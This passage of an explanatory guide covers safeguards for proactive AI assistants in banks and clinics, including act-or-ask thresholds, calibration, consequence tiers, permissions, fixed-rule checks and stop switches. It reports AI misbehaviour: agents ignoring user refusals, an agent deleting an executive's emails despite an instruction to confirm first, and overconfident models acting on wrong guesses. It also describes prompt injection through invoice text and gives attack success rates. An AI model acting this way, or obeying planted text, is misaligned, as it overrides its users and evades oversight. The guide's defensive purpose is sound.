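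Collecting more of the same records may not help. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents 130 requests with details left out. The agents could find some of these details in a history of 3,051 past events, but could get the others only by asking the user. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on the details that the history could settle from 35 to 63 percent, but giving it the full history brought no further improvement. As the model saw more history, the share of necessary details it asked about fell from 34 to 21 percent.

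These agents were responding to requests, so the test does not measure proactive behaviour directly. Still, it shows how a long record can make an assistant less likely to ask about something the record doesn't contain. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often included the option of asking the user but ended up justifying a guess instead.

### The right routine for the wrong person or account

An assistant can do harm by applying a correct routine to the wrong case. Two companies in the same group may send a bank nearly identical invoices but use separate accounts. If a clerk switches between the two open invoices, the assistant may pair one company's invoice with the other's account. Similarly, if a nurse has the records of a father and son with the same name open, the assistant might draft an entry for the father's heart medicine in the son's record.

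The assistant should take the patient's or supplier's identity from the record it is about to change, never from its memory of the previous screen. It should match on a unique number, since two patients or suppliers can have the same name.

A routine that suits one staff member can also be wrong for another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 71 percent when it worked for the researcher and 49 percent when it worked for the grandmother. A clinic that records one doctor's habits should not assume that those habits suit a colleague's patients.

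### A routine that policy has overtaken

A bank might lower the amount above which two people must approve a payment from $25,000 to $10,000. The assistant's records contain 200 payments between those amounts that one person correctly released under the old rule, so the day after the change it prepares an $18,000 payment for a single approval. Similarly, a clinic might start requiring a kidney test from the past six months before anyone renews a certain drug, while the assistant still accepts one from eleven months ago.

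After a month under the new rule, the bank may have only 15 examples of the new practice and 200 of the old one, so a filter that counts repetitions favours the old practice.

Ning and colleagues built small sets of tasks around this sort of conflict. In some, the user had recently changed a habit, such as switching from window to aisle seats. In others, the user's instruction contradicted the usual pattern. In both sets, the agents made worse choices for the user but completed the actions about as reliably as usual, so nothing on the screen would have suggested a problem. When the usual option was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as normal.

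The sets held only 10 to 13 tasks each, but they suggest a practical safeguard. A bank can turn a policy change into an obstacle that the assistant cannot miss, by linking each routine to the policy it depends on and suspending the routine whenever that policy changes. (Gradual drift after launch, which nobody announces, needs monitoring instead.)

### A workaround learned as correct practice

A wrong pattern is hardest to recognise when experienced staff follow it every day. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues documented such patterns in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), a study of five US hospitals. Before giving a drug, a nurse was supposed to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine so that the computer could confirm that they matched. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and analysed records of overridden alerts.

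The study found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on one cart. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2 percent of patients and 10.3 percent of medications.

Most of the nurses were probably just trying to get medicine to patients on time. The researchers identified 31 types of cause, including wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, torn labels, failing batteries and unreliable wireless connections.

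A patient's barcode scanned from a doorjamb looks the same in the computer's log as one scanned from the patient's wrist: both entries show a patient, a drug and a match. An assistant that learned from these records could conclude that the nurse doesn't need to be at the bedside, and offer to prepare the scans for a whole ward in advance.

A similar thing can happen in a bank if a clerk sometimes splits a $15,000 invoice into two payments of $7,500 because one person can approve only up to $10,000 and the second approver is often away. The assistant detects a regular sequence that always gets the supplier paid and may offer to split the next invoice automatically. The clerk's occasional breach of dual control would then become the department's standard method.

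Learning from repetition makes an assistant more likely to learn the wrong pattern. Staff repeat a workaround because the official procedure keeps failing them, and Coco treats the repetition as a sign that they wanted help. Shao and colleagues themselves warn that continual learning may reinforce undesirable patterns. Learning from the best teams, as Skan AI proposes, is safe only if the employer does not define "best" as fastest.

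Some workarounds are reasonable. For example, a nurse in an emergency should not have to wait for a scanner to restart. But a workaround that staff use daily usually points to a fault in the equipment or the procedure, and the hospital should fix that fault before it considers automating the workaround.

### Forty approvals and a new bank account

Suppose a clerk has approved all 40 previous invoices from one supplier, and the next one carries new bank details. The earlier approvals don't justify letting the assistant treat this invoice like the rest.

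Let *p* be the true share of this supplier's invoices that the clerk ought to stop. If the invoices are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no exceptions among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

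With 40 invoices, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5 percent (the exact equation gives 7.2 percent). So a record with no exceptions is still compatible with an exception in about one invoice in 13. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 300 invoices without an exception, or 25 years of monthly bills. The nurse's six identical warfarin renewals are even weaker evidence. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but the exact equation gives a limit of 39 percent.

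Even the 7.5 percent applies only to invoices like the first 40, and none of those had new bank details, which are what matters about the new invoice. For invoices with new details from this supplier, *n* is zero. Since (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is, the 40 approvals are compatible with any rate from 0 to 100 percent for such invoices.

The next invoice may also not be a random draw from the same process as the others, because a fraudster chooses when to submit a false one. The record shows only that the clerk approved 40 invoices, so if one was wrong and nobody noticed, it still counts as a success.

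The bank could instead look at account changes across all its suppliers. If clerks had handled 60 such changes and phoned the supplier each time, that would support a different routine of calling the supplier whenever its account number changes. The assistant could learn this routine only if the clerks had recorded their calls.

### Checks before a routine goes into use

Someone first has to write down every step and condition of the routine in plain language. For the supplier, it might read, "When an invoice arrives and the amount matches the contract, release the payment." A reviewer can then run three checks on it.

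The first check is to compare the routine with written policy, looking for steps that break a rule, such as splitting an invoice, and required steps that are missing. If the bank's policy requires a phone call to confirm any change of account, the supplier routine fails this check because it has no such step. If the policy doesn't mention a step, the reviewer should find out why staff take it before accepting it, since it could be a sensible precaution or a workaround.

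The reviewer should then search the payment system or patient record for counterexamples, such as past cases that met the routine's conditions but in which staff did something else. These records usually go back much further than the assistant's observations. Held payments, and drafts that a doctor changed or rejected, are good places to start. The reviewer should also ask several members of staff when they would refuse to follow the routine, and test the routine on invented cases, such as a pregnant patient or a supplier in dispute.

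If the search finds no exceptions, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often they may still occur in ordinary cases. The reviewer should list the situations that never came up, and the routine should return those to a person.

Finally, the process owner has to approve it. This is the person accountable for the procedure, such as the head of accounts payable or the doctor in charge of a clinic's prescribing. The clerk whose work the assistant recorded should be consulted but should not be the only approver, because people often stop noticing their own workarounds. The vendor cannot fill this role because it isn't accountable for the bank's payments or the clinic's patients.

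The owner should approve one written version of the routine for a defined set of suppliers, amounts or drugs. It is a separate decision how certain the assistant must be before it uses the routine in a particular case. An assistant that keeps learning, as Coco does, can rewrite its own rules within days of approval. In a bank or clinic, it should save each change as a proposal and keep using the approved version until the owner has reviewed the new one.

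## When to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

Even if a bank has approved a routine for the cleaning company's invoices, the assistant still has to judge whether the clerk wants each one handled when it arrives. It can act, ask or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to make this choice using expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user or waited.

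### The threshold for acting

There are four possible outcomes, because the assistant either acts or does not, and the user either wants the action or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome its own utility, but only two differences affect the choice. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, if the user wants the action. Let *C* be the cost of acting, again compared with doing nothing, if the user does not. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected gain from acting is

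*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Doing nothing scores zero on this scale, so acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

Suppose a draft reply to an email saves a clerk $2 worth of time if the clerk wants it, and wastes $1 worth of time to read and delete if not. The assistant should write the draft if the probability that the clerk wants it is above 1/(1 + 2), or one third, so it should sometimes write a draft that the clerk will probably delete.

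Releasing a payment might save the same $2 of time, but a wrong release could lose $20,000. The threshold is then 20,000/20,002, or about 0.9999. One wrong payment in 10,000 would cancel the savings from all the others.

*B* and *C* also change during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Microsoft likewise advises designers to time interruptions to the user's current task. Horvitz adds that a rushed user loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold. Lowering it is reasonable for a calendar but risky in a clinic, because a nurse in a hurry is also more likely to miss a wrong dose.

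The formula depends on what "wanted" means. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. The system's false-alarm rate was 62.5 percent when it used acceptance alone and 22.9 percent when it used both, because people often accept useful help even when it comes at the wrong moment. Acceptance is an even weaker guide in a bank, where a clerk who splits invoices to avoid a second approval would gladly accept help splitting the next one. So *p* should be the probability that the action is both wanted and correct under the official procedure.

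### What a question is worth

Asking costs the user some time, *k*, but gives a person the chance to stop a mistake. Suppose the reviewer catches a share *c* of wrong actions and never rejects a right one. The expected gain from asking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*C* − *k*

Subtracting the expected gain from acting leaves (1 − *p*)*cC* − *k*. Asking therefore beats acting when

(1 − *p*)*cC* > *k*

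The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. For example, an assistant might be 99 percent sure of an action, with a reviewer who catches 80 percent of wrong actions. If a wrong action costs $500 and a question costs $1, asking prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4, so it saves a net $3 on average.

But asking must also be better than doing nothing. In this example, the reviewer misses one wrong action in five, which leaves an expected loss of $1, and asking costs another $1. Asking is 2 cents worse than doing nothing if the action would save the clerk $2, but $7.90 better if it would save $10.

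With the earlier figures, a $1 question about the draft reply is never worthwhile, because it would prevent a loss of at most 80 cents. For the $20,000 payment, the same reviewer would lower the accuracy the assistant needs from one error in 10,000 to about one in 4,000, which is still very demanding. The result also depends heavily on *c*. If the reviewer approves everything, asking costs money and prevents no losses.

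*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a choice among several questions. For each question, a language model generates the possible answers, estimates how likely each is and calculates how much asking would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence cut-offs and other baselines in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the probabilities are the model's own estimates, so any errors in them affect the method's decisions.

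A question is of little use if no likely answer would change what the assistant does. "Shall I pay this invoice?" invites an automatic yes, whereas telling the user that the account number changed on Tuesday and asking whether anyone has phoned the supplier could stop a fraud. *Vision* (2026) suggests matching the question to the source of the doubt. The assistant can ask about a user's general preference if it doesn't know it, or about the present situation if only that is unclear. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it may do better to wait. A clinic's assistant could wait for a blood test due in an hour instead of asking the nurse to guess.

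Sometimes an assistant can learn as much by acting and letting the user correct it as by asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes these corrections when it compares asking with acting. Relying on correction makes sense for a letter's layout, but a correction to a released payment may come too late.

All of this assumes that the assistant recognises when it is unsure. The phone agents that Ning and colleagues tested often did not, and they completed only 26 to 48 percent of tasks the way each user wanted.

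### When stated confidence is wrong

An assistant is well calibrated if the actions it rates 90 percent likely to be right are right about 90 percent of the time. Without calibration, the threshold formula can do worse than a fixed cut-off. When Fu and colleagues applied a cost-based threshold much like Horvitz's to a model's raw probabilities, it achieved an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a fixed cut-off of 0.5. After they trained the model to estimate the probabilities and recalibrated them, the cost-based threshold reached 0.87.

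Recent models are often badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model how likely its work was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

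Newer models do better on finance documents, though not all equally. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions, three times each, about invented credit memos, mandates and similar documents. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, GPT-5.6-sol was right in 81 percent of the answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence, and its average confidence in those answers was 98 percent. Claude Fable 5 was right in 89 percent of such answers, with an average confidence of 94 percent. The real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million."

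A gap of this size can turn an expected gain into a loss. If an action has a benefit of $2 and a cost of $20, the threshold is 0.91. An assistant that is 98 percent confident will act, because at that confidence the expected gain is $1.56 per action. If it is right only 82 percent of the time, it will lose an average of $1.96 per action.

Buyers can't assume that a more accurate model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Small models can be especially poorly calibrated. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated by 13 to 15 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-9B, the small model used in the desktop assistant Coco, overestimated by 38 to 41. A clinic that keeps its screenshots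 on the nurse's machine may therefore have to use a small model that is worse at judging its own reliability.

These tests measured whether a model could predict its own success, not whether it knew what a user wanted. *PULSE* (2026), a proactive health agent for cancer survivors, provides closer evidence. When it inferred whether people wanted help managing their emotions, its balanced accuracy rose from 66 percent at a confidence of about 0.40 to 92 percent at 0.85 or above. The confidence scores were useful for ranking its guesses, but the researchers did not test whether they were accurate as probabilities.

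A bank or clinic can recalibrate its own assistant:

1. Record the assistant's confidence in each guess, including guesses it did not act on.
2. Have staff judge whether each action was wanted and correct.
3. Group the guesses by confidence and work out the share that were right in each group.
4. Use that share as *p*. If guesses rated 95 to 100 percent were right 82 percent of the time, *p* is 0.82.

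The first step matters because, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, an assistant that records only its offers cannot detect when it wrongly stayed silent. Each routine also needs its own figures. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a single correction for all tasks would leave confidence too high on the hard ones.

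Recalibration can make an assistant's confidence accurate on average, but it can't add information about individual tasks. A statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error, the typical gap between stated and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01. The corrected confidence scores would reflect the model's failure rate of about two in three, but they still barely separated good work from bad (0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

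Confidence estimates may be more reliable late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored models' confidence on the same scale during long web research tasks. It scored no more than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end, because the models often abandoned one line of search for another. The programming results were poor even at the end, so waiting may not help with every kind of work. Still, an assistant should estimate *p* again once it has staged the action, instead of relying on its first estimate.

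Ordinary code outside the model should compare the model's confidence with the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when the penalty for a wrong answer was raised, the models' confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they did not decline to answer as often as that confidence implied they should. An instruction such as "be careful, mistakes here are serious" is therefore a weak safeguard.

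### Why some actions need a fixed prohibition

Even a careful recalibration is not enough for rare, irreversible harms. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 30,000 payments without an error to be confident that the assistant's error rate is below one in 10,000. A department that handles 200 invoices a month would need more than 12 years to process that many.

Setting *C* very high doesn't solve the problem, because if the assistant reports 100 percent confidence, the expected loss is zero however large *C* is, and the action passes. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence before it started the programming tasks was 99 percent.

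Expected utility also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A clinic could save a few minutes on each of thousands of prescriptions, and the total might outweigh a serious bleed in one patient who never agreed to that trade, if someone assigned a small enough loss to the bleed.

In Tang and colleagues' scheme, the assistant compares an action's benefits and costs only if someone has verifiably authorised the action and the probability of severe harm is below a set limit. Requiring authorisation is sound, but the harm limit relies on the assistant's own estimate of the risk. A prohibition based on a fact in the record is safer. For example, Thongprayoon and colleagues describe hard-coded rules that block a potassium prescription if the patient's potassium level is above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre, whatever the model concludes.

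The main objection to a fixed rule is that it also blocks actions that would have been right. Some patients will wait longer for a prescription, and some suppliers will be paid late. But the rule restricts only the assistant, so a doctor can still sign the prescription and a clerk can still pay the supplier. The usual harm is a delay, which the assistant can shorten by preparing the work and alerting someone.

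Some warnings should also be mandatory. If a supplier's account number has changed, the assistant should flag the change even if it calculates that the clerk would rather not be interrupted.

### Consequence tiers

Most actions have stakes between those of a draft email and a $20,000 payment, and staff can't calculate the costs of each one. Consequence tiers let a bank or clinic decide in advance when the assistant should act, ask or do nothing. The table uses the two criteria Chu and colleagues proposed for medicine, harm and reversibility, and adds the number of people affected and how long an error would take to detect. Like the OCC's illustrative tiers, it is a starting point, and nobody has tested it in a trial.

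| Tier and rule | Severity of an error | Reversibility | People affected | Time to detection | Steps from the two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act without asking | Seconds wasted | Nothing to undo | The user | Immediate | Show the invoice beside the contract, and its account number beside the one on file. Open the patient's record and list the dose, tests and last appointment |
| 2. Prepare, and leave the rest to a person | Minutes of rework | Delete or correct the draft | One supplier or patient | At the next review, usually the same day | Enter an invoice without releasing it. Draft a low-risk refill and place it, unsigned, in the doctor's queue |
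| 3. Ask before each action | Loss or harm that someone can still prevent or repair | Possible for a limited time | One supplier or patient | Within that time | Release a small, recallable payment to an unchanged account. Place a warfarin draft in the doctor's queue |
| 4. Never act | Large loss, serious injury or death | Impossible or uncertain | One person or many | Possibly too late | Change the account on file, record that someone phoned the supplier, or release a large payment or one to a new account. Sign a prescription |

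An action belongs in the highest tier it reaches in any column. Averaging the columns could put an action that might kill someone in a lower tier because its errors are quick and easy to notice.

How soon someone would notice an error matters because an action may be reversible only for a limited time. A bank might be able to recall a payment for a few hours, but the cleaning company that should have been paid may not complain for three weeks. If nobody is likely to notice the error in time to recall the payment, the bank should treat the payment as irreversible.

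A familiar action can require more caution when it affects more people. Correcting the dose in one draft affects one patient, while changing the default dose in a template affects everyone whose prescription uses it.

The warfarin draft is in tier 3, above other refills, because a draft with last month's dose looks just like a correct one. The assistant should ask the nurse to confirm the dose against the latest notes before the draft reaches the doctor. Showing a clerk two account numbers is a tier 1 action only if the clerk compares them. If the clerk relies on the assistant's conclusion that they match, a mistake could do as much harm as a wrong payment, so the comparison belongs in the same tier as the payment.

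Tier 3 must not undo dual control, so an assistant that entered an invoice should not also release the payment, even with the clerk's approval. A brokerage firm that follows FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of payment systems would move every release to tier 4 and have a person enter the invoices.

The formulas still help in tiers 1 to 3 but do not apply in tier 4. In tiers 1 and 2, they help the assistant decide whether an offer is worth the interruption, and in tier 3, whether to ask or leave the task alone.

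### Silence after a prompt

LookOut treated silence as a no. If the user did not respond, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then showed an apology and disappeared. A bank or clinic should keep this rule and never let the assistant go ahead because a prompt has timed out, since a nurse who has not responded may be with a patient.

In a clinic, though, the assistant can't drop a request just because nobody answers. If the nurse doesn't answer a question about a warfarin refill, the patient could run out of tablets. The assistant should return the request to the ordinary refill queue, marked as unfinished, and alert a named person if the patient's supply is running low. It should also record "no answer" rather than a refusal, because recording a refusal would teach it to stop asking busy people.

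### Refusal

If someone refuses an action, the assistant should drop it. It should not try to get the same result another way, ask a colleague instead or ask again an hour later. It may ask again only if a relevant fact has changed, for example if a supplier has since settled a disputed bill, and it should say what changed. Even the best model in KnowU-Bench ignored about one refusal in six, so separate software should block the refused action.

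The assistant also needs to find out how far a refusal extends. A payments clerk who says "no" might mean that the invoice is wrong, that they are busy or that the assistant should never handle this supplier. *Vision* suggests short replies for correcting the assistant, such as "not true for me" or "do not use this information." The assistant could offer the clerk "not now," "not this invoice" and "never for this supplier." If the clerk just closes the prompt, the assistant should leave that invoice alone and draw no wider conclusion.

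### Standing permission

Standing permission lets the assistant repeat a type of action without asking each time. Tang and colleagues recommend that each permission name its object, purpose and duration. A bank might write, "Until March 31, enter invoices from these 12 suppliers, up to $2,000 each, if the amount matches the contract and the account has not changed." They would keep permissions in a protected record that changes only when someone verifiably grants, alters or withdraws one. The clerk's 40 past approvals would not count as permission, however confident they made the assistant.

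Permission should lapse on its end date, and the assistant should suspend it sooner if the policy changes or the person who gave it leaves the job. Nobody can give permission for someone else's decision. For example, a nurse may let the assistant draft refills, but a doctor can still exclude their own patients. When two instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the narrower one.

Tang and colleagues would verify a withdrawal of permission before it takes effect, as they would a grant. A bank or clinic should instead stop the assistant first and verify afterwards, because a mistaken pause usually causes some delay, while a mistaken action may do far more harm. Anyone who works with the assistant should be able to pause it without giving a reason, but only the process owner should be able to restore the permission. A withdrawal should stop the assistant's actions but leave its mandatory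 warnings on. Otherwise, a fraudster with a stolen login could withdraw permission to silence the alert about a changed account.

Withdrawal of permission must also apply to work already under way. If the clerk withdraws permission at 2 p.m., a payment the assistant scheduled at noon for 5 p.m. should not go out. The assistant should cancel what it can, leave the remaining drafts for the clerk to keep or delete, and list any steps it has completed so that the clerk knows what still needs undoing.

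## Automatic checks and access limits

Consequence tiers set out what an assistant may do, but its model might not follow them. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that surrounds such agents, treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy, overgeneralise or follow a hostile instruction, so it leaves enforcement to other software.

Mistakes can also be hard to spot afterwards. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a small model as an airline's customer service agent and found that 78 percent of its failures produced no error message. For example, the agent might cancel a booking that the airline's policy protected, and the booking system would accept the command. Banks and clinics therefore need barriers that don't depend on someone noticing the mistake.

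### A separate login with narrow permissions

An assistant that operates the screen is easiest to run under the login of the employee it observes. This defeats dual control, because a payment system checks only that two different logins were used, and the assistant can enter and approve the same payment under two employees' logins. If it misreads an account number when entering an invoice, no one independently checks the number, and the record names a clerk who may not have been at the computer.

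Anyone who uses another person's login gets all of that person's access. Almazora reports that criminals increasingly use brokers' logins to clearing-firm platforms, which give access to every account a broker handles. An assistant given the same login for a task involving one account could also reach all the others.

Frontier Enterprise's opinion piece *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch* recommends registering each agent the way a bank registers an employee, with a named human owner and a written scope. For supplier invoices, the assistant's account could read contracts and the supplier file and enter payments, but not edit the file or release payments. The payment system should also block one assistant from releasing a payment that another entered, because two accounts that run the same model and the same learned routine will probably make the same mistakes.

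Narrow permissions can block a lot of legitimate work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks each action against written rules before it runs. In one test, the program let agents read records but change nothing. Direct attacks on the agents succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, down from 57.9 percent, but the agents completed only 12.5 percent of their ordinary tasks, down from 53.1 percent. In telecom support, where tasks rarely required a change, the agents did as well as before. A clinic should therefore grant permission for each kind of change separately, for example by letting the assistant draft a refill but not edit the allergy list.

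Permissions also cannot prevent harm caused by what an assistant says. Five kinds of medical attack, including some that made the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded 21 to 37 percent of the time. A nurse may act on a misleading summary even if the assistant cannot change the record.

### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email or document as text, with no firm boundary between instructions and material it should only read. It can therefore mistake a sentence in a supplier's invoice for an instruction, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

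A proactive assistant is also vulnerable because it often has no user request to compare with the text it reads. An invoice marked "final notice, new account confirmed by phone" contains no instruction, but it makes payment look expected and a call to verify the account look unnecessary. Even without malicious intent, a forwarded message about one patient's prescription could lead the assistant to infer that the nurse wants to renew another patient's.

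A more capable model is not necessarily safer. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks planted in content succeeded 3 percent of the time against the smallest unguarded model, 37 percent against the second largest and 28 percent against the largest. The smallest model may have resisted mainly because it was bad at following any instruction.

Permissions have to hold even when the assistant has been misled by text it reads, so they must depend on facts that the text cannot change. LeanGuard uses the organisation's database and a log of earlier events, and it ignores a note saying that the customer has already approved. *ActGov* (2026) points out that the same value may be harmless if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. ActGov can use a language model to classify where a value came from, but a bank can more simply take account numbers only from the supplier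 file and let only authorised staff change that file.

### Limits on amount and rate

An amount limit caps the size of each payment, and a rate limit caps how many payments the assistant can make in a given time. Together they limit how much the bank can lose before staff notice a fault. If an assistant can send ten payments an hour of up to $2,000 each, and staff take three hours to notice a fault, the bank could lose 10 × $2,000 × 3 = $60,000. A daily limit of $15,000 on total payments would cap the loss at that amount.

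The bank also needs to track the total paid to each supplier, or the assistant could get around the limit by splitting a large invoice into smaller payments. Payments in progress should count towards the total. LeanGuard reserves part of the allowance before an action starts and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown, so a payment that times out does not automatically go out twice.

A vague limit can be both too strict and too lenient. *SAFECLAW-R* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that uses a language model to apply written safety rules. The guard did worst on bulk email, where its rule was unclear about how many recipients were too many. It could block a genuine newsletter to 50 people, yet a plausible story about a one-time announcement could lead it to refer a mailing to 500 people for review instead of blocking it.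 The paper recommends a hard ceiling that no explanation can lift, and compulsory review for a range below it. Payment limits should work the same way.

Limits do not stop small thefts, and they delay genuine payments at busy times such as the end of the month, though staff can make the extra payments themselves. The assistant should not look for a way to fit under the limit. Sankar and colleagues built a feature that searches for a similar, allowed action, such as spending 40 units when 70 would exceed the budget. That may be useful for some tasks, but with supplier invoices it could teach the assistant to split payments.

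### Fixed-rule checks

A fixed-rule check is ordinary code that compares a proposed action with the organisation's records and always gives the same answer for the same data. Five such checks cover much of the clerk's and the nurse's work.

| Check | What the code compares | What it misses | Good work it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account number with the supplier file and with accounts the bank has paid before | A false invoice from a known supplier | The first payment to a new supplier |
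| Duplicate invoice | Supplier, invoice number, amount and date | The same bill with a new number | Two genuine bills that look alike |
| Dose range | The dose with the usual range for the drug and patient | An outdated dose within that range | An unusual dose that the doctor chose deliberately |
| Allergy | The drug's ingredients with the allergy list | An allergy recorded only in a free-text note | A drug blocked by an outdated entry |
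| Patient match | The patient number on the request and on the record | A request that already carries the wrong number | A request with an old number after two records were merged |

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a payee check on simulated banking tasks. The agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. Planted instructions succeeded in 46.5 percent of attacks without the check and in none of 288 with it. Ordinary task success fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, but with only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The check blocked payment of one genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent sent the payment to a different known payee, which the rule allowed.

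SafeClaw-R wrongly stopped or questioned 7 of 205 safe operations (3.4 percent) in Google's office applications. At that rate, a clinic that gave its assistant 60 tasks a day would have about two needless interruptions daily. The rules often matched a noun regardless of what the user was doing, so SafeClaw-R treated a request to discard drafts as risky.

Fixed text patterns made the correct decision 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for SafeClaw-R. But those decisions required interpreting free wording. Fixed rules remain the better choice for structured fields such as account numbers and doses, which can be compared without that interpretation.

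A set of rules can improve average results even when one of them mostly blocks legitimate actions. In the airline test by Reddy and colleagues, a rule about cancellations blocked 161 actions, all of them correctly, while a rule about baggage blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. A set of four rules that included both still raised GPT-5.2's task success from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers did not repeat that experiment. Broad rules can be worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules raised alarms in 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

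Someone also has to check the rules themselves. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into code, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the steps needed to authenticate the user. Their software repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft airline rules for defects like this. By replaying old transcripts, the researchers also found that a rule that looked sound blocked 96 percent of the legitimate actions it applied to. A bank can similarly run each new rule on last year's payments and count how many genuine ones it would have stopped.

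If a check crashes, the action should not go ahead. LeanGuard follows this principle, but Reddy and colleagues let the action through to avoid adding false blocks. Their choice suits an experiment on task success but not a payment system. Where possible, the check should be built into the payment or prescribing system, so that it applies to staff as well as the assistant.

### Staging and a second check

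A staged payment or prescription can become out of date while it waits, so the system has to check it again at release. For example, if the assistant enters an invoice on Monday and the bank disputes the bill on Tuesday, Monday's check won't reflect the dispute.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 16 kinds of computer operation, such as deleting a file or granting access. They deliberately changed the data between the check and the action. An early check then gave no more protection than no check at all, with unsafe results in 45.5 percent of trials either way. (That figure depends on how often the researchers forced a harmful change, so it does not predict the rate in an office.)

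Blocking an action whenever its record had changed prevented the unsafe results but also stopped 80 percent of the actions for which the change was harmless. Checking only the facts that mattered stopped none of those actions. This check prevented every unsafe result it was designed to catch but missed all five additional hazards that its rules did not cover.

The facts that matter for a refill include the current dose, allergies and the date of the last supply. A new phone number in the patient's record should not delay the prescription.

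The system should itself track which version of a record the assistant read. When the researchers relied on the version number the model reported, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models reported the wrong number.

### Delay and reversal

Delaying an action after it is released leaves time for a warning to arrive before the action takes effect. For example, when a supplier's account details change, a bank could hold payments to the new account for three working days and automatically notify the supplier at its old email address. Without the notice, the delay might achieve little, because the real supplier may not yet know that anything is wrong.

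A clinic should base any delay on how much medicine the patient has left, since a patient with two tablets cannot wait the few days that most suppliers can tolerate.

Reversing an action is less dependable. Even if the bank has the right to recall a payment, a fraudster may withdraw the money first. A clinic can ask the pharmacy to cancel a prescription, but this helps only until the patient collects the medicine. Before the assistant uses a routine, the bank or clinic should write down and test the steps for reversing it. A person should decide whether to reverse an action, because an assistant that has misread the situation could also cancel a correct payment.

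### A stop switch with a named owner

Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a Meta executive had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The deleted emails could not be recovered. A stop switch that depends on the assistant obeying a message can fail when it is needed.

Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure began with one missed server and grew so costly partly because the firm had no effective way to stop it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

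The software Knight installed in 2012 reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. On the server the technician missed, that setting started the old code, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer worked.

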